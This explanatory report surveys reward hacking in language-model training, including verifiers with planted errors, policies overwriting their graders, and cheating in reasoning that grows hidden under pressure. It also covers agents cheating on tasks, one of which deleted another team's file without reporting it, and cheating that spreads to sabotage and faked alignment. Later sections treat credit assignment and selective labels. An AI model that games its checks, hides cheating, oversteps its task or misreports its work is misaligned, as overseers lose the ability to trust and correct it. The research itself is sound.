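Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers a program can always compute. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with verifiers they had altered to make particular errors, then tested each model's true accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
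|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The two keywords earned the same reward, but the models trained on them behaved differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of the answer and mostly went on to solve the sum. Once nearly every answer contained the word and earned a 1, rewards within each group no longer differed, and learning stalled. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output, so they lost their initial ability to do the arithmetic. By contrast, in the coin-toss experiments of Shao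 and colleagues, writing Python was associated with better answers. Whether a habit is harmful depends on the model and the task, so it is hard to judge from the verifier alone.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t*:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is the one that a perfect verifier would assign. A positive C means that answers with the trigger are right more often than the average answer. The team then gave OLMo a separate training run for each of 51 three-word phrases, with the verifier accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

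| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | C | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

In the last of these runs, the model eventually just repeated its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign at the start, but it was about half as common, and it faded as the model learned to solve the sums. So multiplying an exploit's frequency by its reward is a good guide only for the first few steps. After that, the exploit competes with honest work, which earns more reward as the model improves.

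When "python" got its undeserved reward only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier. The same competition may explain this, since a model that solves 85 percent of its sums gets more reward by solving them than by using a trick that works half the time. When the trigger was rewarded 80 percent of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 percent to a low conditional advantage, but that measure depends on true correctness, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded.

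A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer rewarded strictly fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably pushed the model to guess consistently high or low.

Policies also learn to avoid false negatives, usually with less harm. One of the planted errors rejected every answer in English, so at first the models received almost no reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

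These errors are artificial and the task is simple. But the main pattern held across three repeats and in a 32-billion-parameter model, and similar collapses have occurred with verifiers whose errors were unintentional.

### Collapses under ordinary verifiers

Gupta and Joshi collected several such cases, most of them involving language models as judges. One policy began 94 percent of its outputs with the same empty phrase because the judge tended to accept it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on competition mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into answers with no content. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who tried the setup once would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

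Specialised judges failed too. With one verifier trained for the job, reward and true accuracy diverged near step 450. When a model that scores individual reasoning steps was used to reward whole answers, a small policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71 to 31 percent. Another such model had withstood deliberate attacks before training, but 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the answers, which suggests that much of what the policy learned was phrasing that the scorer rewarded.

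Ordinary programs used as checkers are harder to fool, but models can still exploit their errors. One checker for logic puzzles tested whether the model had labelled each example correctly, but not whether it had found the rule behind the labels. Models learned to list the labels one by one, and after about 250 steps their reward and true performance diverged.

The worst results came when the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. In one study, the policy tried this early in training, failed and stopped, but later tried again and succeeded. By the end, one model cheated in 99.9 percent of its attempts and could solve 1.2 percent of the problems honestly. Policies learned to overwrite the grader most readily when honest attempts rarely earned reward, as expected when training reinforces attempts by how far their reward exceeds the average.

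A judge's overall accuracy still matters. In one comparison, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a rough guide, because training changes the policy's answers.

### Verifiers that get worse during training

When the model verifier's detection of wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 percent, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32 to 83 percent. If it accepted 90 percent of right answers throughout, its J would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.07, removing most of the learning signal. The decline in detection occurred outside training and probably happened because stronger answer-writing models make more plausible mistakes. Training adds a second cause, because it selects for mistakes that the verifier accepts.

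In some studies, checking errors became more common as the model learned to exploit them. When one model was rewarded for matching the majority vote of its own answers, the accuracy of its rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In medical training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a strong judge. In the arithmetic experiment where the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

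An audit before training therefore measures the verifier's errors on answers that the policy will soon stop writing. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy reward alongside the one used for training. They treat drift in these error rates as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key, because most of the direct evidence comes from verifiers without one.

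### Training that taught concealment

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with built-in shortcuts. In 72 percent of the cases where a model exploited a shortcut, its reasoning contained an explicit rationale. Penalising such reasoning during training adds another reward signal that the model can exploit, because the penalty misses any cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention.

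*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but solutions that showed signs of cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those signs are a fair measure of all cheating, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

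In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, mentions stayed about constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any released model. Even so, an overseer who judged progress by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

### How often current models cheat

Released models cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 percent. The rates of these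 two Google models differ almost eightfold, so training on rewards does not inevitably produce heavy cheating.

The test covers more than fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

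Low rates of cheating may not carry over to harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Its explanation is that current training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. Developers most want to use AI on problems at the edge of its ability, where honest attempts often fail.

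Detection is also imperfect. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model tried to cheat in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of its 475 runs. The models did not always admit it when asked, and reading their reasoning did not reveal every case. The institute uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. It warns that cheating can make models look more capable than they are and mislead users whose tasks are hard to check.

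### Whether learned cheating spreads

A model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a trick that earns reward on one task can become more likely on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in the research in which a policy only inherits the cheating its original model already did, and another in which training amplifies it. The paper concludes that sharing parameters across questions can both suppress and amplify cheating.

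Even a small amount of cheating in the starting data can lead a model to cheat. In a study that Gupta and Joshi report, Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance only stalled. Most models in both groups did not learn to cheat, which fits neither account perfectly.

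In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the more worrying finding that learning to cheat on tests can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and fake agreement with its training in situations unrelated to the tasks. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. Whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour may therefore depend on whether the training context marks the cheating as forbidden.

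Two other studies found similar effects. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of minor cheating, in tasks that spelled out how the reward would be calculated, and found that the cheating carried over to new tasks. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. These experiments show that cheating can spread, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does in normal training, because researchers often supplied the cheating, or the knowledge of it, themselves.

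### Defences and how well they work

One reason for optimism is that policies never find many of the exploits open to them. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model that already followed instructions, it never wrote "python", so the error that had ruined the other models had no effect. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy found six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two.

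Weak tests can also be harmless in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on leaky and repaired versions of the MBPP programming tests, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made a difference of only 0.20 on new problems, and the number of wrong programs they accepted did not grow over 800 steps. Perhaps the accepted wrong programs had too little in common for the policy to learn from them. A stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might still find a pattern.

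Developers can look for loopholes in a verifier before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) recommends fuzzing verifiers, or feeding them large numbers of odd inputs to see what they wrongly accept. In Zhang's study, an audit of 16 answers per task predicted where the leaky tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. Audits before training can find particular loopholes, but they can't guarantee how the verifier will perform later.

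Simple repairs sometimes work very well. Thaman cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by securing the test environments, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated settings, describes an agent that learned to overwhelm the judge with elaborate text. The exploit stopped after the developers added one general check on style.

Judges can also be improved. After researchers retrained one on the inputs that had fooled it, the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses in the original experiments disappeared. But a fresh search found new inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. Retraining had fixed the known weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't show how long a policy would take to find the others.

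Another approach is to use a trustworthy verifier occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step, and runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse under "python", they needed it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work. For many tasks, no perfect verifier exists, or it costs too much to use that often.

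Blatant cheating is fairly easy to spot after the fact. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases in programming tasks, and that extra hidden tests added little. In other work, an auditing agent flagged all six training runs in which a policy had exploited a judge. Subtler exploits, in which code follows the literal instructions but misses their purpose, are much harder to detect.

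The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers have tested each defence so narrowly. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. No defence has yet worked against random, fixed and exploitable errors together. Tests on long agent tasks have so far examined finished models, and none of the 58 studies in the survey trained a policy on such tasks to see which errors it would learn to exploit.

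## Outcomes that arrive late

Long tasks are hard to learn from even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose an AI agent spends three months on a research project and gets an accurate verdict at the end. The verdict doesn't show which of the project's thousands of decisions mattered. An agent that takes on one such project at a time gets only four verdicts a year. Each verdict may also be out of date when it arrives, because developers have retrained the agent or the field has changed.

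Delay makes learning harder because many decisions share one result, few rounds of learning fit into a year, and the learner or the world may have changed before the result comes in.

### What parallel practice fixes

Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers on a platform that can run more than 10,000 separate workspaces. If each workspace completes one 12-hour task, the developers get 10,000 results in half a day. A single agent working without a break would need almost 14 years.

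But all the copies finish at the end of the 12 hours, so training can't use any of the results until then. Running more copies makes each update more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait. This allows at most 730 rounds of learning a year. At that pace, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take about 14 years.

Developers can partly make up for the shortage of learning rounds by overlapping them. If they start a new batch every hour, results arrive hourly after the first 12 hours, but each batch comes from a version of the policy about twelve updates old. Training methods can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old attempts that the current policy would still be likely to make, but the correction gets worse the more the policy has changed.

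Parallel practice can't help with a changing world, and it works only for tasks that developers can copy. A model can make 10,000 forecasts about next year's economy today, but nobody can score them until next year. One recession could also make most of them wrong at once, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent attempts would.

### One reward for every step

In group-relative training, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is a tolerable approximation for a short answer. Zhang's (2026) survey of 69 papers, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a grade-school mathematics problem at 3 to 10 reasoning steps, but agents in one software-repair setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins such an attempt, training penalises every sensible action after it as heavily as the mistake itself.

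Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions caused a result. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how training gets this wrong by reinforcing useless steps in successful attempts and suppressing useful steps in failed ones.

Comparing attempts solves part of this problem. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task and 8 succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. In 8 of the attempts, the agent began by reading the documentation, and 6 of those succeeded. Reading the documentation was therefore credited with +1 six times and −1 twice, an average of +0.5. The first steps in the other 8 attempts averaged −0.5. A useless step, such as reformatting a file, should appear about equally often in successes and failures, so its credit averages to zero over many groups of attempts.

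In a single group, luck has a large effect. If the agent reformats the file in 8 of the 16 attempts, chance alone typically gives that step an average credit of about 0.26, positive or negative. This is half the size of the credit for reading the documentation, which was an unusually important choice.

### How many attempts it takes

Most choices matter less. Suppose one option raises the success rate from 50 to 55 percent. In groups where the agent takes each option half the time, the better one earns an average credit of only about 0.05, a fifth of the typical effect of chance. A standard formula gives the number of episodes, or complete attempts, needed with each option to detect the difference:

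n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, which is roughly 1,560 episodes with each option and 3,120 in all. Detecting an improvement of 10 points would take about 385 episodes with each option, and detecting an improvement of 1 point would take about 39,000.

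The time this takes depends on the delay and on whether the attempts can run together:

| Time until each result | 3,120 attempts, one after another | 3,120 attempts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 22 days | 10 minutes |
| 12 hours | 4.3 years | 12 hours |
| 3 months | 780 years | 3 months |

Training can update the policy before any result is statistically significant, because many small, noisy updates can add up to a change in the right direction. The same episodes can also provide evidence about many choices if those choices vary independently. But a longer task has more choices that might correlate with the outcome by chance. If 50 of them make no difference, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will still flag two or three on average.

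### Why long tasks make training noisy

A July 2026 paper by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), *From Outcomes to Actions*, splits the noise in an update into two factors. At any given point in a task,

variance of the update ≈ E[‖g‖²] × Var(R − b)

The vector g is the change to the model's parameters that would make the chosen action more likely, and E[‖g‖²] is its average squared length. R is the final reward, and b is the baseline that training subtracts from it. The formula is an approximation because the length of g can depend on the same things as the reward, though the paper presents the formula as an equation.

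A second result in the paper, on the cost of a poor baseline, is exact:

extra variance = E[‖g‖²] × (b − b*)²

Here b* is the baseline that gives the least noise. If the length of g is unrelated to the reward, b* is the policy's chance of success from that point on. Group-relative training uses the group's average reward as the baseline throughout, although the chance of success can change a lot along the way.

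Suppose a research agent succeeds in 25 percent of its attempts overall, but in 90 percent of those where it finds the right document. After it finds the document, the variance of the pass-or-fail result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Using 0.25 as the baseline instead of 0.90 adds 0.65², or about 0.42, which makes the update nearly six times as noisy. If the search fails and the chance of success drops to 5 percent, a baseline of 0.25 adds 0.04, while using no baseline would add only 0.0025. Jiang and colleagues measured this mismatch in a search task and found that it could get worse as they allowed the agent more turns.

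No universal multiplier gives the noise from length alone, as Zhang points out in a survey that first appeared in April 2026. The noise also depends on the baseline, on how the updates for different actions are related, and on the paths the policy tends to take. Jiang and colleagues write that the variance can grow exponentially with length, and an earlier, less careful passage in Zhang's survey puts the signal for each action at roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns.

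The amount of noise depends on how many of a task's steps involve an open choice. If an agent would do exactly the same thing at 99 of a task's 100 steps, g is close to zero at those steps and they add almost no noise. A task with 100 open choices is much harder to learn from, even though it has the same number of steps. A large number of steps is a reason to expect trouble, but a developer can't use that number alone to work out how many more attempts the agent will need.

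### Methods for dividing the credit

Several methods keep the same final outcome but divide the credit for it unevenly among actions. Hindsight credit methods favor actions that look more sensible once the outcome is known. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews a successful attempt with the result in its prompt. The method calculates how likely the model would now be to take each action, and gives extra credit to actions that score above the average for the attempt.

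With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with hindsight scores raised success on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 77.6 percent under group-relative training to 91.4 percent. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, success rose from 66.1 to 73.8 percent, and the agent needed about 5.8 steps per task instead of 7.8. Calculating the scores took 8.3 percent of the training time.

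The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Tan and colleagues took the figures for group-relative training from an earlier paper. Huo and colleagues list higher figures from a different paper, 83.3 percent on ALFWorld and 75.0 percent on WebShop. Against those figures, the ALFWorld gain shrinks to 8 points and the WebShop gain disappears. A rival method that compares actions taken from the same situation did almost as well, with 90.8 percent on ALFWorld and 72.8 percent on WebShop.

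Jiang and colleagues also use hindsight, but their method gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful attempts. It compares actions by meaning, so two wordings of the same search count as nearly the same action. The version that did best overall kept a fixed collection of past successes, so it could still learn when every attempt in a new group failed. This version therefore draws on earlier results as well as redistributing the current one.

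Return decomposition trains a second model to predict the final result from an unfinished attempt. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

credit for step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

Return decomposition credits each step with the change it makes to the predicted chance of success. If finding a document raises that chance from 25 to 90 percent, the step gets a credit of 0.65, while reformatting a file gets about zero. RUDDER introduced the method in 2019, and Zhang describes several later methods based on it for language models. A related method estimates how much the chance of a right answer falls when it leaves out a step, and its developers report 3.4 times the training efficiency of the group-relative method on reasoning problems. The predictor used in return decomposition is itself a scorer, and a policy could learn to exploit its errors.

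Developers can also shorten the task. Liu and colleagues found it infeasible to train an agent on full attempts at reproducing a paper, which could take more than 12 hours. They first trained their agent to imitate long recordings of another model's work, which they cut into overlapping pieces that each began with the instructions and the paper. Its average score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, then four, then six, and its score rose to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 respectively.

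| Method | Test | Before or comparison | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight scores (Tan and colleagues) | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| | WebShop | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Similarity to past successes (Jiang and colleagues) | Search questions, 3B model | 34.7% | 39.2% |
| | TextCraft, a crafting game, 7B model | 87% | 93% |
| Imitating shorter pieces (Liu and colleagues) | PaperBench | 38.6 | 55.9 |
| Growing time limits (Liu and colleagues) | PaperBench | 55.9 | 62.6 |

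The largest gain in the table came from imitation, so it is evidence that cutting long examples into shorter pieces makes them usable, but it doesn't show that this solves credit assignment. The gain from raising the time limit in stages is also hard to interpret, because the agent got more training at each stage too. On SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, reinforcement learning raised the number of solved tasks from 304 to 314 out of 500, which could easily be chance.

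### What redistribution cannot add

A pass-or-fail result provides the answer to only one yes-or-no question, however a method divides the credit among steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, concludes that such signals become less informative as tasks get longer, in both training and evaluation. A model that redistributes the reward supplies the missing information from its own estimates of which steps matter. Those estimates may be good for tasks involving shopping sites or kitchens, because language models contain a lot of information about both. They are less likely to be good for research that nobody has done before.

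Zhang proves that records of past attempts can fail to show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between two databases and always succeeds. It chooses based on some detail of each task that is missing from the records. Perhaps the first database would have worked for every task and the second for only half of them, or the reverse. The records would be identical either way, so no method could tell the two cases apart using the records alone.

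Knowing the outcome can also make a good decision look bad. For example, an agent may query the most promising source and find it offline. The query was still the right choice given what the agent knew, and penalising the query would teach the agent to avoid good sources. Zhang notes that most current methods do not distinguish poor decisions from missing information.

New trials can settle these questions. If developers can restore the exact situation before a decision, they can have the agent try each option many times. The average difference in results is then an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect under those conditions. This takes more computation and requires an environment that developers can rewind, which is possible with a simulated shop but not with a real negotiation.

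Feedback during the task also provides new information. Huo and colleagues used the environment's messages, such as "Nothing happens" after a useless action, to adjust the credit for each step, and reached 96.0 percent on ALFWorld. Redistributing credit was only part of the reason for this result. Rewards for intermediate steps also create problems.

### How people manage delays

People also do badly when their actions take time to have an effect. The best-known evidence comes from the beer distribution game, which Sterman (1987) describes in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. Players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each tries to hold enough beer to fill incoming orders without paying to store too much, but the beer they order arrives after a delay. The players' orders and stock swung widely, and they did far worse than they could have.

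Sterman explains their decisions with a simple rule:

order = expected sales + α × (desired stock − actual stock) + β × (desired goods on order − actual goods on order)

The values of α and β measure how strongly a player responds to each gap. The last term matters because of the delay. A shop that needs 1,000 items a week and waits six weeks for delivery should always have 6,000 on order. Players paid too little attention to what they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

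The resulting error can be large. Suppose a shop is 400 items short, delivery takes four weeks, and the manager orders an extra 400 every week until the first lot comes. By then the manager has ordered 1,600, and the shortage turns into a surplus of 1,200 once they all arrive. The manager then cuts orders sharply, which causes another shortage.

Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own decisions had caused. Sterman suggests this makes learning harder, because people look for the solution in the wrong place. In an earlier experiment, participants making investment decisions in a simulated economy also produced large cycles, even though nothing outside the economy was rising and falling. The same kind of rule explained an average of 85 percent of the variation in their decisions.

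Uncertainty about customer demand does not fully explain these results. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told all the players how demand would vary and removed the usual operational causes of the swings, but the swings persisted. Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, found that people performed worse as delays lengthened. Awareness of the problem may not help much. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), participants recognised what made an inventory task complex but could not cope with it, whether they saw the results in tables or in graphs.

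Researchers disagree about how far practice helps. *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, a 1993 study of decisions about new products, found that repeated trials improved average performance but did not reduce the harm from more complex feedback. Fu and Gonzalez found that players of the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice, which they present as a challenge to the view that people can't learn such tasks. Both findings can hold if practice teaches people to handle a particular system but not how delays work in general. Most managers also lack the chance to practice that both experiments provided, since a simulation can compress months of waiting into an afternoon and then be restarted.

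These experiments are better evidence about controlling a system with delays than about judging finished work, but overseers do both. Suppose a team reviews an AI system's work, and a change to its review rules takes two months to affect the number of failures. If the team tightens the rules every week until failures fall, it will make about eight changes before it sees the effect of the first. The team could keep a list of changes whose effects have yet to appear and check it before making another, much like tracking goods on order.

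## Outcomes that are confounded or seen only in part

Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is a senior doctor at Roosevelt Hospital in Manhattan who, in 1905, was famous for spotting typhoid in its earliest stages. He went from bed to bed feeling each patient's tongue and announced which patients were coming down with the disease. His predictions came true a week or so later, but he was spreading typhoid with his unwashed hands. Thomas (1980), in *The Right Track*, tells the story through his father, then an intern there.

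The doctor who predicted typhoid after feeling patients' tongues got prompt, accurate and plentiful feedback, since the patients did have typhoid. But he couldn't tell from it whether they would have caught the disease without the examination. Typhoid was also the most common disease on the city's hospital wards, so some of his predictions would have come true even if he had made them at random and with clean hands. He could have found the error by making his predictions on sight, then feeling only half of the tongues and comparing the two groups.

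### How poor judgment earns good results

Hogarth and a fellow psychologist, Hillel Einhorn, analysed this kind of story more generally in a 1978 paper in *Psychological Review*. They began with evidence that clinical predictions often had little or no validity, and asked why people trusted their judgment anyway. Their 1981 review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarises the answer. People who select cases usually see only how the selected ones turn out, and three things besides skill affect those results. The base rate is the share of all cases that would succeed anyway. The selection ratio is the share of cases the judge accepts. The treatment effect is whatever acceptance itself does to the chance of success.

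Suppose a committee receives 100 research proposals and picks 20 to fund, but its picks are no better than random. Sixty percent of the proposals would succeed without funding, and funding raises that to 80 percent, so on average 16 of the 20 funded proposals succeed. The committee concludes that it is good at choosing research, and it never learns what happened to the 80 proposals it rejected.

A formula that follows from the definition of correlation shows how the factors combine:

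hit rate = b + φ × √(b(1 − b)(1 − s) ÷ s) + t

Here b is the base rate, s is the selection ratio and t is the treatment effect. Skill is φ, the correlation between the committee's decision and whether the proposal would have succeeded without funding. The committee above has φ = 0, so its hit rate is 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. A second committee has a little skill (φ = 0.2) and its funding makes no difference (t = 0), but its hit rate is also about 0.8.

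| | No skill, funding adds 20 points | Some skill, funding adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Funded proposals that succeed | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Rejected proposals that succeed without funding | 48 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Success rate of rejected proposals if funded | 80% | 55% |

Tracking down the rejected proposals would barely help to tell the committees apart, because 48 successes and 44 are too close. Instead, the committee would have to fund some of the proposals it wanted to reject. A single round of 20 grants is not enough, because reliably telling an 80 percent success rate from a 55 percent one takes about 50 proposals in each group, by the earlier formula for comparing two success rates.

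When judges have different selection ratios, comparing their hit rates can be misleading, because a selective committee can look much more skilled than a generous one whose decisions correlate equally well with success. With the same φ, the second committee would have a hit rate of about 70 percent if it funded half of the proposals and about 89 percent if it funded a tenth.

Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment. This happens partly because of how people remember results. In William Estes's experiments with simulated opinion polls, participants remembered how often an outcome had occurred, not its probability. Estimating a probability also requires attention to the times when the outcome did not occur, so a committee that remembers only its 16 successes cannot estimate its skill.

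Even people who understand the problem may choose not to solve it. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can predict which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. The better service brings larger tips, which confirm his predictions. He could test his predictions by giving some of the promising customers poor service and some of the unpromising ones good service. But if they are any good, the test will cost him money.

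### The selective-labels problem

Statisticians and computer scientists now study these missing outcomes as the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them using information that nobody recorded, such as how they behaved in court. Two defendants with identical files can therefore pose different risks, and the one who stayed in jail may well have been the riskier.

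Medicine has had the same problem for longer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many cases they missed among the rest, so their estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong. Data for predicting recovery from neurological injury are also incomplete, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery anyone can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills the gap with experts' guesses about what would have happened to the other patients. Using these guesses is probably better than leaving those patients out, but the experts have never had outcomes for such patients to check their judgment against.

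A system that retrains on the cases it accepted can drift very far from the truth. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example that works as follows for a lender. Ninety percent of applicants are of type A and 10 percent are of type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't go below zero. It predicts these chances of repayment:

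type A: 1 ÷ (1 + e^θ)

type B: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ)

If the lender could see every outcome, training would set θ to zero, which gives both types the same predicted chance of repaying. But any θ above zero makes the lender accept only type B, so it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. All the type B borrowers repay, so retraining pushes θ as high as it can go. If the limit is 5, the model predicts a 99.3 percent chance of repayment for type B and a 0.7 percent chance for type A.

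The example is artificial because the model cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. A more flexible model could raise its estimate for type B without lowering its estimate for type A. But the accepted cases would still not correct a low estimate, even if there were no noise and the applicants never changed.

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to reweight the data. If a survey reaches too few young people, the analyst can count each of their responses more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such methods often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. One reason is that reweighting needs at least a few examples of every kind of case, so an analyst can't give more weight to a type of borrower the lender has never accepted. The paper proposes using the experts' own decisions as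 evidence where they consistently agree. This is sensible if their agreement reflects real knowledge, but experts may also agree because they were all taught the same mistake.

### What partial remedies can identify

Differences between decision-makers can substitute for an experiment if cases go to them more or less at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 700, of whom 91 fail to return to court. An algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 900 and reject the 200 it rates riskiest. If 70 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only outcomes that the court recorded, so it can't show how the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail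 would have behaved.

Researchers have used related methods to assess judges despite the missing outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He found that at least 32 percent of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning roughly that they did not weigh the risks accurately and consistently. Einhorn and Hogarth's analysis would lead one to expect these results, because judges cannot see which of their detentions were mistaken.

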